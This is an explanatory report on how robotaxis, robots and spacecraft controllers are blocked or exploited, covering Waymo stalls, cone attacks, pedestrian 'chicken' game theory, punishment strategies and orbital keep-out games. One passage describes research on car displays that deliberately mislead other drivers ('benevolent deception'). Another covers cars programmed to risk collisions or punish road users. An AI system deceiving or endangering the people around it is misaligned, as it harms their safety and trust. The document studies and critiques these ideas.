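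Dozens of Waymos stalled in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, in the gridlock after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Several ran out of battery, and crews had to tow them away. One resident said he sat in traffic for two hours. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the cars had become stuck in traffic lanes and brought key streets to a standstill. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup matches and the Super Bowl.

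The reports on the fireworks don't show how much of the delay came from a shortage of remote staff. Extra remote staff couldn't have moved a car that had traffic on all sides or recharged a flat battery. Once the batteries ran out, the number of tow trucks mattered more. Each stage of recovery can handle only so many cars at once, so when many cars need the same stage, its capacity limits how quickly they can be recovered.

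These stalls are hard to staff for because a single cause can stop many cars at once. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymos caused gridlock because they couldn't get through junctions where the traffic lights were out, according to Barmann. A company that staffs for its average number of requests for help will have too few people on a day like that. An opponent who wants to overwhelm the remote staff would also need to stop many cars together. The cyclists with cones were much too slow to do this, but the mass booking sent dozens of cars to one street at the same time.

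Better software could make the problem worse by letting Waymo expand its fleet without hiring more staff. The company plans to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. If each car needed help only a fifth as often as in the example, the staff would be just as busy as before. But a stall that affected the same share of the fleet would involve 500 cars, and the seven spare people would need almost two and a half hours to get through them. One remedy would be to let staff send a single instruction, such as how to treat junctions during a power cut, to every car with the same problem. This would do little for cars stuck for different reasons.

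### Charges, laws and company responses

Denver prosecutors have declined to charge the man who has been egging Waymo's robotaxis. A spokesman said they didn't believe he had committed a crime, because there was no damage. According to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, Waymo disagrees, citing cleaning bills and the time its cars spent out of service. As of 3 December 2026, officials were still investigating whether any charge would fit. Prosecutors are also working with the city attorney to find another legal way to make him stop.

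In 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with felony vandalism after four incidents involving Waymos. But police classed the May 2026 attack on the occupied car only as "malicious mischief". Waymo refused the passenger's request for the car's video. Barmann reports that the police can't seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wants to press charges. The passenger therefore had little say in whether anyone investigated.

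These cases depend on damage to property, which a cone on a bonnet usually doesn't cause. Members of Safe Street Rebel would speak to NPR only anonymously because it was unclear whether their actions were legal, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. Laws against obstructing traffic might apply to placing cones on cars, but none of these cases has tested whether they do. Someone who stops a car without damaging it may therefore face less legal risk than someone who scratches one.

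California's newest rules mostly put duties on robotaxi companies. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks traffic law. Companies must also staff an emergency line that connects police and firefighters to a remote operator within 30 seconds. These rules should help when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, but they don't give a trapped passenger the same right to a quick answer. If the same people answer both kinds of call, the passenger may have to wait longer during an emergency.

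Waymo has mostly responded publicly to people who block its cars by condemning vandalism and supporting the police. Barmann writes that the company hasn't done much about passengers trapped during attacks. Waymo could fairly easily add a horn that passengers can use and an emergency button that puts them at the front of the support queue. Neither would move the car, but the horn might attract help, and a member of staff responding to the button could check the cameras and call the police.

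### Roadblocks that the car must obey

A company could make its robotaxis harder to trap by programming them to push through gaps more assertively, but some people have the right to block them. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol held back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that crews could clear debris. In a traffic break like this one, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to keep everyone behind them.

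Potter describes a Waymo that reached the front of the queue, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated (*A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*). An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo eventually settled back into its lane. The Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or afterwards, so the officers had to stop the car with their own vehicles. The reports don't establish why the Waymo tried to pass.

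In both this freeway roadblock and the one in Denver, another vehicle stops in front of the robotaxi and leaves a gap at the side. The company would want its car to take the gap in Denver, but on the freeway the car must stay where it is. Measuring distances and speeds more accurately wouldn't help the car distinguish the two cases, because the right response depends on whether the person blocking it has the authority to do so.

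A car that stops for a fake roadblock usually loses a few minutes, but one that drives past a real roadblock could hit people working on the road. It therefore makes sense for the car to stop by default and ask remote staff to check. An opponent can still delay the car until the check is finished, which is another reason to have enough staff. The case for waiting is weaker when someone is smashing the windows, because staying put is then dangerous too.

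If Waymo made its cars less sensitive to cones to defeat the man in Denver, it would risk more of them driving into closed freeway lanes. Some were already doing so while cones were trapping others in Denver. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that three of the company's cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed, after at least eight similar incidents since the start of October. The software may recognise cones more easily around a stationary car than in a line at freeway speed.

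California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV acted mainly because Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, though it also cited the traffic break. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every state. To resume them in California, the company must prove that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

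### Recognising an officer

Later that month, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles to change how they respond to closed freeway lanes and to people directing traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The change for manual traffic direction followed a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but then something hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The order to stop seems to have lapsed once the car could no longer detect the officer.

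Making the car remember an order to stop until someone cancels it would fix this, but it would also let a person in a high-visibility jacket raise a hand, walk away and leave the car waiting indefinitely. Hogan asks a similar question about someone who isn't a police officer waving a robotaxi through a red light. A safer rule would let the car obey almost anyone who tells it to stop, but only until remote staff have checked the scene. The car would need much better evidence before it obeyed a signal to break a traffic law.

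California's new rules also let local emergency officials block the cars electronically by sending companies a temporary "do not enter" zone. Cars already inside must leave and no others may enter, according to Sierra Daily News. Maxwell writes that companies must clear the area within two minutes, but California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* says they have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid it. The second account seems more realistic, since a car in gridlock may be unable to leave.

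A message is a much better signal of authority than a uniform or a row of cones if the company can verify who sent it. The system would need strong protection, because anyone who could fake a message could clear every robotaxi from a neighbourhood. It also takes some preparation, so it wouldn't help when officers improvise a roadblock on a freeway. In that case, the car still has to recognise a police vehicle and stay behind it.

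### Counting the cases

Nobody knows yet how often people block robotaxis on purpose. The Denver figure of 30 comes from Waymo, whose investigator had reported only seven of those attacks to the police. If that share is typical, police records miss about three-quarters of such cases. The dozens of cases counted in San Francisco in 2023 were part of a campaign whose organizers wanted attention. Newspapers may never report less visible cases, such as someone stepping in front of a car for fun.

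Crash statistics don't help much either. Companies reported 927 crashes to the federal road safety regulator in a 12-month period, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, but that count excludes cars that stop for a cone without crashing. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles (6.4 million kilometres) a week, so such incidents are probably rare per mile, even if there are many times more than the known cases.

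The attacks with cones and eggs, the attack on the occupied car and the mass booking were clearly deliberate. No known opponent caused the stalls at the traffic light, during the power cut and after the fireworks, but an opponent could learn from them what makes the cars stop. Those stalls also affected far more people than the man in Denver has.

California now requires companies to report immobilised vehicles, system failures and hard braking, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. These reports should provide the first systematic figures. They would be more useful if companies also had to report how long each car was stuck, who freed it and whether someone had blocked it on purpose.

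## Pedestrians and drivers who learn that a car will always yield

Most pedestrians only want to cross the street, but they can hold up a self-driving car just as well as people who deliberately stop robotaxis by putting cones on them. A car that must never hit anyone has to wait for each person who steps out, so people who know this have little reason to let it go first.

### The freezing robot problem

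Researchers first described this problem as one that occurs even when nobody takes advantage of the robot. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, pointed out that existing navigation algorithms failed in dense crowds. Once the scene became complex enough, the planner classified every path forward as unsafe, and the robot froze.

Robots freeze in crowds partly because they are uncertain where people will go. A cautious planner avoids everywhere that each person might go, and in a crowd these areas soon cover the whole floor. But *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier work that a robot could know everyone's exact path and still freeze if it had no model of how people cooperate. People in a crowd make room for one another, so a gap often opens only when someone walks towards it. *Robot navigation in dense human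 crowds* therefore proposes predicting the movements of people and robot together, so that the robot can count on people to make room.

This works only if people make room, and they may not bother if they have learned that the robot always stops. Researchers now also use "freezing robot problem" for this case, in which people push in front of a robot because they know it will give way.

How badly a car freezes depends on how busy the street is. Suppose people step out at random, λ of them per second on average, and the car needs t seconds without anyone in front of it. A standard result for random arrivals gives its average wait:

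(e^(λt) − 1) / λ − t

If the car needs a four-second gap between pedestrians, its average wait is about 0.9 seconds when people step out at an average rate of one every ten seconds, 50 seconds at one per second, and 25 minutes at two per second. Human drivers avoid these waits because many pedestrians hold back for them.

### A game of chicken

In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Millard-Ball used the game to analyse how pedestrians and self-driving cars would share a street. In an earlier summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he explains that pedestrians today usually give way even when they have priority, because they have more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car will not be drunk or distracted, so people can cross in front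 of it with impunity as long as it has room to brake. He imagines city centres in 2050 where pedestrians cross at will and children play basketball in the road. Cars might also cut in front of one another, since each could rely on the other to brake.

A small example shows why. Suppose that waiting costs either side one second, and that a collision costs each side as much as a delay of 100 seconds:

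| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian walks |
|---|---|---|
| **Car waits** | Each loses 1 second | Car loses 1 second |
| **Car goes** | Pedestrian loses 1 second | Each loses 100 seconds |

If the car always waits, a pedestrian loses nothing by walking and one second by waiting. Walking is the best response every time.

If the car goes with probability q, a pedestrian who walks loses 100q seconds on average, which equals the loss from waiting when q is 1%. The same calculation applies to the car, so in the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its odds, each side refuses to yield 1% of the time. Both refuse in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or one encounter in 10,000.

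If Waymo's fleet had one such encounter in each of the 4 million miles it drives a week, it would hit 400 people a week. The car wouldn't gain from this, because it would still wait 99% of the time and, once the collisions are counted, lose an average of one second per encounter, the same as a car that always yields.

Collisions become much rarer if we assume, more realistically, that one is as bad as a million seconds of delay, or about 12 days. Each side then refuses to yield once in a million encounters and both refuse once in a trillion, so the same fleet would hit someone about once in 4,800 years. But nobody would notice that a car refuses once in a million encounters, so pedestrians would treat it as one that always yields. The threat would work only if the manufacturer announced it and people believed the announcement.

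A manufacturer commits to a rule before the pedestrian moves, so it could instead choose a higher probability of going. In the original example, if the car goes 2% of the time, a pedestrian who walks faces an average loss equal to two seconds, so an informed pedestrian waits, but the car still waits 98% of the time. To save much time, the car would have to go nearly always, and then it would run over anyone who hadn't heard about the rule, such as a small child or a tourist looking at a phone.

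Regulators seem unlikely to accept cars programmed to cause an occasional crash deliberately. Camara and Fox favour a game-theoretic approach, but in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022) they call this undesirable and unethical. They add that courts might regard a deliberate programming decision as premeditation, which separates murder from manslaughter. Human drivers also pose a small risk to people who step into the road, but mostly by mistake.

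Regulators might accept a milder version. In a 2018 consultation paper, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales asked when automated vehicles should be allowed to edge through pedestrians. The commissions were concerned that people who know the cars will always stop "may take advantage of this", according to an extract in London Reconnections' *Law Commission asks if driverless cars can nudge pedestrians*.

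### How drivers treat Waymo's cars

Drivers seem to leave Waymo's cars less room than they leave human drivers when cutting in. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used Waymo's own recordings to compare 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymos and 9.57 metres for the other cars. The difference was almost as large when they compared only cars travelling at similar speeds.

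The researchers suggest that drivers may be exploiting the car's caution, or may have learned that it brakes reliably and adjusted their sense of what is safe. The recordings can't show which explanation is right. Gaps of less than 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo, at 9.1% against 14.4%, so drivers weren't cutting in as closely as they could. The Waymo also tends to leave more space ahead of it, which may affect where people cut in.

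Cars that cut in front of a Waymo were going a median of 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for cars that cut in front of human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues call this a higher closing speed and see it as another sign of exploitation. But they define it as how much faster the car in front is going, so the gap was widening, which makes a short gap safer.

One recommendation is for automated cars to add at least 2 metres to their safety margin when another car might cut in. The extra space would give the car more time to brake, but it would also make cutting in easier for the next driver.

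Drivers can only treat an automated car differently if they recognise it. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites earlier work in which drivers changed their behaviour only when they could identify the automated cars by sight. This gives companies a reason to leave their cars unmarked, though a car with a large sensor on its roof is hard to disguise. In its response to the UK consultation, published by the Scottish Law Commission, the research project Driverless Futures notes that some developers fear labelled cars won't function properly because people will behave differently around them. It also cites the opposing principle that a machine should be recognisable as one.

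### Sequential Chicken

In the example above, each side makes a single decision, but a real car and pedestrian can watch each other for several seconds as they approach. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models this as a series of games called Sequential Chicken. The model divides both paths into boxes, and on each turn the car and the pedestrian simultaneously choose to move one box (slow) or two (fast). If only one slows, the other gets ahead and passes first. If they make the same choice, they stay level and play again, closer to a collision.

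The solution works backwards from the crossing point. If the car is y boxes away and the pedestrian is x boxes away, the value of that position, v(y, x), is the value of a two-by-two game with these four outcomes:

v(y−1, x−1), v(y−1, x−2), v(y−2, x−1), v(y−2, x−2)

A simplified version is easy to solve by hand. Suppose that slowing costs one second, a collision costs 100, and the game is settled as soon as only one side slows. Let V be each side's expected cost if they are still level after the current turn. In equilibrium, each side slows with probability

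p = 1/2 − 1/(2V)

and its expected cost before the turn is (V + 1)/2. On the last turn V is 100, so p is 49.5% and the expected cost is 50.5. That figure becomes V for the turn before, and so on. With ten turns left, p is only 8%. Both sides therefore start out bold and become more likely to slow as they get closer.

The probability never passes one half because the model doesn't let anyone stop completely. If both sides slow, they are still on course to collide, so neither can be sure that slowing will help. Over ten turns, they collide about once in 240 encounters. The car's average delay falls to 0.68 seconds, compared with one second if it always yielded, but the collisions add the equivalent of another 0.42 seconds, leaving it slightly worse off overall.

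A car that can stop would collide less often, but the threat of a collision remains. Fox and colleagues conclude that if each side can judge the other's intentions only from its position, the best strategy for both must include some chance of letting a collision happen. They suggest adding other signals to reduce that chance.

### A test with a real vehicle

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) ran the first test of Sequential Chicken with a real vehicle and human subjects. They used a small one-seat car that plays the game whenever its camera detects a pedestrian who would reach the crossing point at about the same time as the car. Each of 27 volunteers crossed its path 20 times.

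For safety, the car could go no faster than 0.2 metres per second. To match this, volunteers had to put a foot on every floor tile, which made them about 3.5 times slower than usual. A person in the car held down a switch and could cut the power by letting go.

Soni and Fox had to remove pedestrians from the car's obstacle map so that its usual software wouldn't stop or steer around them. The switch replaced those safety systems. A car with a working safety constraint could not have posed the same threat, because the constraint would have overridden any decision to keep going.

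Of the 5,773 data points recorded, 572 involved a conflict, and the pedestrian won 57% of these. This is weak evidence of how well the strategy works. After each crossing, the experimenter moved the car's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the car had won, which pushes the results towards an even split. The experiment also had no comparison with a car that always yields.

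The pattern of yielding is more informative. As the model predicts, the closer the volunteers came to the crossing point, the more likely they were to have yielded. The match was poor in the last metre, where the model predicts that people slow about half the time but nearly all the volunteers slowed, though few got that far without yielding.

The model fitted best with a collision cost of three seconds, although the car's program assumed 100. The lower figure doesn't show how much people value their lives, because the car was too slow to do much harm and the volunteers knew that someone would step in. Camara and Fox report a similar figure from an earlier laboratory study in which pairs of people walked towards each other. When they tested people in virtual reality with a more realistic car, the fitted cost was close to infinite.

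A car that used the three-second figure on a real road would be very dangerous. In the one-shot game, each side would refuse to yield a third of the time, so both would refuse in one encounter out of nine. Soni and Fox suggest future versions of the car could use values closer to those inferred from pedestrians. This would be reasonable only if the values came from people who believed the car could hurt them.

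The operator had to make three emergency stops in 540 crossings. Each time, the volunteer said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the operator and would have been less aggressive without the switch. These volunteers seem to have exploited a guaranteed stop, though the experiment wasn't designed to study that behavior.

### Discomfort instead of danger

Camara and Fox argue that a car doesn't need to threaten a collision, because a smaller penalty can have the same effect if the car imposes it more often. They mention sounding the horn, spraying jets of water and coming uncomfortably close, which is the option they have studied most.

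The one-shot game shows how often the car would have to do this. If the penalty feels as bad as a delay of d seconds and the car imposes it with probability q, walking is on average as bad for the pedestrian as a delay of qd seconds. To deter the pedestrian, this has to exceed the one-second delay from waiting. Soni and Fox suggest that their three-second figure may partly reflect people's dislike of a near miss. If so, the car would have to impose one on more than a third of the people who walk in front of it. If the penalty feels no worse than a one-second delay, it won't deter anyone, even if the car imposes it every time.

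A car that comes close to pedestrians on purpose also has less margin for error. A car travelling at 5 metres per second needs 4.6 metres to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the car is 2 metres wide, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second takes 1.4 seconds to get past its front, and the car covers 7.1 metres in that time. When the car is between 4.6 and 7.1 metres away, the pedestrian can't walk clear in time and has to rely on it to brake. Camara and Fox call this the trust zone. The car could frighten people by braking late, but it crosses this zone in half a second, and a wet road could easily remove that margin. At 1 metre per second it can stop within 0.6 metres, and a mistake is less likely to cause serious injury. Discomfort is therefore a plausible penalty only at about walking pace.

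It is unclear whether a car could legally penalize pedestrians, for example by soaking them. Camara and Fox compare the issue with a 2014 controversy over Facebook, which had shown some users sad news stories as an experiment without asking them. A horn also disturbs everyone else on the street. These penalties are aimed at people in a hurry, and they probably wouldn't deter a protester who wants to stop the car and would welcome footage of being soaked.

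A car could also bluff, for example by signaling that it will go first and then yielding. Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, studied displays on the outside of a car that tell other drivers what it will do, and whether they could be used for "benevolent deception", which misleads the other driver because this is better for both sides. In their model of a driver turning left across the car's path, successful deception could improve safety in 40 of 484 cases. In their virtual-reality experiment, the display made encounters less efficient when participants didn't trust it.

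Any bluff that people meet regularly has this problem. A pedestrian who knows that the car always yields in the end loses nothing by ignoring the display. If enough people learn this, they may also ignore the display when it is accurate.

### Punishment on a one-lane bridge

If a car meets the same driver repeatedly, it can yield now and make the driver pay for it later. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, worked out how a car could do this at the lowest cost to itself. They call the result a Stackelberg punishment:

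choose π_A to maximise V_A(π_A, M(π_A)), subject to V_B(π_A, M(π_A)) ≤ θ

Here π_A is the car's strategy, M(π_A) is the other driver's best response to it, and V_A and V_B are the rewards to the car and the driver. The limit θ is the most reward the car will let the driver get while punishing them. Without this limit, this is the ordinary Stackelberg problem from the first section.

Cooper and colleagues tested the idea in an online game. A participant and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took. Each participant played 20 rounds and had the right of way in half.

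The control group of 18 people met a car that always backed off the bridge to avoid a collision. The 37 people in the experimental group met a car that behaved the same way until a driver bullied it, by taking the bridge out of turn or by stopping it from finishing. In the next round, the car drove onto the bridge and blocked the driver for 18 seconds, which limited the driver's earnings to 2 cents. If the driver behaved well after that, the car cooperated again. The car also honked during the bullying and throughout the punishment.

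| | Always yields | Punishes bullying |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 37 |
| Bullied the car at least once | 16 | 31 |
| Bullied it more than once | 16 | 17 |
| Called their own driving fair | 32% | 73% |
| Called the car's driving fair | 91% | 85% |

Everyone who bullied the yielding car did it again, compared with just over half of those who bullied the punishing car, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0016). Most of those who bullied the punishing car again stopped after a few rounds. One participant wrote that "anything I gained by doing that was quickly lost in the next round".

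People hardly thought less of the car for punishing them. The difference between 91% and 85% wasn't statistically significant. In the control group, most people bullied the car while admitting that their own driving was unfair, so knowing the rules of the road didn't restrain them. (The control group's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 18 people, so the survey may have covered a different number.)

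The horn may explain some of the effect, because the car that punished people was also the only one that honked. Cooper and colleagues say that participants didn't understand the car's behaviour without the honking. Based on the survey comments, the researchers think the punishment mattered more than the horn, but they didn't test the two separately.

More recent work supports the assumption that drivers adapt to how an automated car behaves. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving-simulator study in which people responded differently to cars that yielded, cars that didn't and cars that adjusted to them. The results don't show whether punishment changes drivers' habits.

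### Punishing people on a real road

In the bridge game, the car could easily punish a driver because it met the same one every round, could always identify the offender, and had nobody waiting behind it.

Repeated meetings matter because a punishment that may never come deters drivers less. In the simplified version of the game that Cooper and colleagues solved, a driver earns about 12 cents by going first and 10 by going second. Bullying gains the driver 2 cents, and the punishment costs 8 or 10. The punishment deters someone who cares only about money if its probability is above 20 to 25%. In the experiment, punishment was certain except after the last round.

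A fleet could improve the odds by sharing its records, so that any of its cars could punish someone who had bullied another. This might deter a commuter who uses the same junction every day. But if an offender has only a 1% chance of meeting the fleet again and being recognised, the punishment would have to be more than 100 times what they gain. Going first saves them about four seconds, so a car would have to block the road for more than 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, to deter them.

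Recognising a car by its number plate is fairly easy, but recognising a pedestrian probably means identifying their face. Camara and Fox note that European data-protection law requires consent for processing data on individuals. The car also has to judge correctly who was at fault. Suppose that 10 people in every 1,000 bully the car, and that it wrongly identifies 5% of the other 990 as bullies. It would punish about 50 innocent people along with the 10 offenders.

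Sparing bystanders is harder still. If a car joins the queue behind the offender every six seconds, an 18-second block also delays three other drivers. It delays the robotaxi's own passenger too. Blocking hardly works against pedestrians, because they can usually walk around a stationary car.

Someone who wants to jam a street could also exploit the punishment by bullying one robotaxi so that the next one blocks the road. Waymo is already in trouble for cars that obstruct traffic by accident, so it is unlikely to want to program them to do it on purpose.

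Fines would avoid most of these problems, because they keep the road open and fall only on the offender. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, model a cyclist who crosses in front of an automated car. Without a fine, the cyclist always crosses and the car always stops. With a fine of 15 points, the cyclist waits and the car goes. But Michieli and Badia also raised the cyclist's payoff for waiting when they introduced the fine. With the original payoffs for waiting, a cyclist who expects the car to stop would still be better off crossing unless the fine exceeded 17. They also assume that every offender pays. If the police caught only one in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed 1,700.

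## Spacecraft that must keep their distance from an opponent

A spacecraft that keeps moving out of the way uses up propellant, which it usually can't replace. Researchers study this problem with a game called lady-bandit-guard, in which one spacecraft, the bandit, tries to reach another, the lady, while a third, the guard, tries to stop it. The bandit may also have to stay outside a keep-out zone around the guard. Despite its name, the bandit could be a legitimate inspection or repair craft.

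### A guard that blocks the way by parking

Let r be the radius of the keep-out zone around the guard, c the distance that the bandit must get to from the lady, and g the distance between the guard and the lady. Of all the points within c of the lady, the one farthest from the guard is on the lady's far side, at a distance of g + c. The task is therefore impossible if

g + c < r

because every point close enough to the lady is inside the keep-out zone. With r = 200 metres and c = 50 metres, any guard within 150 metres of the lady makes the task impossible. The guard doesn't have to chase the bandit or even know where it is.

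If the guard is slightly farther out, at 170 metres, the bandit can come within 50 metres of the lady from about a quarter of all directions, on the side away from the guard. The guard can close this gap by moving a little over 20 metres.

Holding such a position costs very little in orbit. Engineers usually describe the motion of one spacecraft relative to another on a circular orbit with the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations:

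x″ − 2n·y′ − 3n²·x = u_x

y″ + 2n·x′ = u_y

z″ + n²·z = u_z

Here x is the distance above the other craft, y the distance ahead of it and z the distance to the side. The constant n is the angle the craft moves through per second in its orbit, and u is the acceleration from the thrusters. A craft at rest directly ahead of or behind the other needs no thrust to stay there, because every term on the left is zero. A guard can therefore stay 100 metres ahead of the lady with only small corrections for effects such as air drag.

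Moving around is less intuitive. A craft that fires its thrusters to speed up climbs into a higher orbit, which takes longer to complete, so it falls behind. After a whole number of orbits it has drifted by

drift = 3 × change in speed × time

At an altitude of 500 kilometres, one orbit takes about 95 minutes, so a craft that speeds up by 0.1 metres per second ends that orbit about 1.7 kilometres behind where it would otherwise have been.

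### A softened keep-out zone

In the 2026 Capture the Satellite competition of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a spacecraft called the bandit had to get within 5 metres of another, the lady, while staying more than 10 metres from a third, the guard. The competition ran in a simulator built on the video game Kerbal Space Program. A bandit that treats the keep-out zone around the guard as a hard constraint can't get past a parked guard. *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (Sportelli, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning controller, which treats the zone as a soft constraint.

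At each step, the controller predicts how the craft will move, plans a sequence of thrusts, carries out the first and then plans again. Slack variables let the plan enter the keep-out zone, but add a penalty when it does. A second layer adjusts the weights in this calculation as the situation changes. When the bandit is within 80 metres of the lady, it multiplies the weight on position by 12 and the weight on matching the lady's speed by 80. When the guard is close, it also increases the minimum distance from the guard by at most 8%.

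If the controller can't find a plan, it reduces the weight on the keep-out zone to 50% of its normal value, then to 30%, then to zero. It also sets the weight to zero whenever it determines that the way to the lady is open. Sportelli and colleagues write that the safety constraints remained active throughout, which is hard to reconcile with a weight of zero.

In 1,000 simulated runs, the bandit reached the lady 940 times and ran out of time 44 times, and the guard caught it 16 times. Timeouts were almost three times as common as captures. In some of the runs that timed out, the bandit had backed away from the lady to recover its distance from the guard. The paper lists violations of the keep-out zone among its measures but gives no count, so the success rate doesn't show how often the bandit violated the zone on its way to the lady.

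A smaller comparison gave less impressive results. The adaptive controller succeeded in 72% of 25 runs, a version with fixed weights in 60%, and a basic version in 28%. The difference between the first two is only three runs and could easily be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 72% and 94%, because if the true success rate were 94%, a result as low as 72% would occur only about once in 2,000 sets of 25 runs. The encounters in the comparison may have been harder, but the paper doesn't include this information.

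The guard's strategy was also not a best response to this controller. The competition's organisers wrote it without the controller in mind, while the controller's designers could tune their weights in the same simulator. A guard designed to exploit the controller's rules might crowd the bandit until no plan satisfied the constraints, since the controller would then put less weight on staying away from the guard. Softening the keep-out zone solves the problem of the parked guard but may make the controller easier for a more aggressive guard to exploit.

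### What keep-out zones cost a pursuer

*Convex Pursuit–Evasion Games for Spacecraft Proximity Operations on Circular and Elliptical Orbits* (Iskender, 2026) measures how much keep-out zones hinder a spacecraft that strictly obeys them. An inspector starts 500 metres from a target that tries to evade it and has half its thrust. Each commits to a plan for the next 300 seconds. Without keep-out zones, the inspector finishes 228 metres from the target. With three zones in between, it finishes 306 metres away, 78 metres farther.

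The target escapes either way, because the inspector would have to get within 50 metres. Part of the 78 metres may also come from the method of calculation. With a different penalty setting, the solver found another route that satisfied every constraint and ended 255 metres from the target. The position of the zones matters too. When Iskender arranged them to leave a corridor 10 metres wide, the detour added only 7 metres.

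These zones were fixed obstacles, and the target never came within 81 metres of any of them. A target might gain more by fleeing in a direction that kept the zones between itself and the inspector. A guard that carried its own zone with it could probably do better still.

Iskender first tried a simple penalty for entering the zones, which failed because it outweighed the goal of pursuit. The resulting plan sent the inspector away from its target, and it finished 965 metres away. The method that worked took 67 seconds to compute, compared with about 25 milliseconds without the zones. That is too slow for a craft that has to keep replanning during a five-minute encounter.

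### When better planning changes the outcome

In *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games*, Eddy, Al-Husseini and Kochenderfer (2026) tested when a craft's strategy affects the result and when its hardware determines it. For 90 combinations of relative thrust and propellant, they compared simple feedback rules, which react to current positions and speeds, with planners that simulate hundreds of possible thrust sequences. They counted a difference as meaningful if it changed the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

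In lady-bandit-guard, planning helped the guard a great deal. Against each of the four most dangerous bandits, the best planning guard did meaningfully better than the best feedback guard in 56 to 74 of the 90 combinations. Against one bandit with equal thrust and propellant, the best planning guard protected the lady in 83% of encounters, the best feedback guard in 1%, and a guard that did nothing in none. Some feedback guards missed a bandit by 35 to 40 metres, and unlimited propellant didn't help them. The planning guard that intercepted that bandit had predicted its approach to the lady.

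The rules of the game made this planning necessary. The guard had to get within 10 metres of the bandit, while the bandit only had to get within 50 metres of the lady. Eddy and colleagues chose these distances so that a guard waiting beside the lady wouldn't automatically win. If the bandit had respected a 200-metre keep-out zone, the guard could have won by waiting there, without any planning.

One bandit turned away whenever the guard came within 300 metres, and it rarely reached the lady. A similar bandit that thrust straight at the lady also rarely succeeded, so the result doesn't show that turning away caused the failures.

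In a plain pursuit with no lady to protect, propellant usually mattered more than planning. Against five of the six evading strategies, the choice of pursuer made a meaningful difference in at most 15 of the 90 combinations. If both craft burn their propellant along the line between them, the pursuer can close the gap only if it has more to spend. When the fleeing craft had the same thrust but only three-quarters of the pursuer's 5 metres per second of propellant, the best pursuer caught it 84% of the time. (Engineers measure propellant by the total change in speed it allows.)

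These pursuers knew exactly where their target was. With a sensor whose estimates were off by 3.5 metres on average, the same planner's success rate fell from 84% to 5%, while a simpler rule's rate stayed near 30%.

### Why satellites move out of the way

Most real satellites never face a guard, but they do have to avoid debris and other satellites. Tracking services predict close approaches hours or days ahead and alert the operators, who decide whether to move a satellite based on the probability of a collision as well as the distance. A common threshold for moving is a probability of 1 in 10,000.

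If the uncertainty in the predicted positions is the same in every direction, a standard approximation is

P = R² / (2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

where R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted miss distance and σ measures the uncertainty. Suppose R is 10 metres. With σ = 100 metres, the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 if the predicted miss distance is less than about 280 metres. With σ = 200 metres, this distance grows to about 450 metres. But with σ = 1 kilometre, the probability never gets above 1 in 20,000, even if the prediction is a direct hit, because the objects could be almost anywhere.

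An opponent can affect alerts without coming any closer. A satellite that manoeuvres often is harder to predict, so it may trigger alerts at a greater distance. If its position becomes uncertain enough, it may instead stop triggering them.

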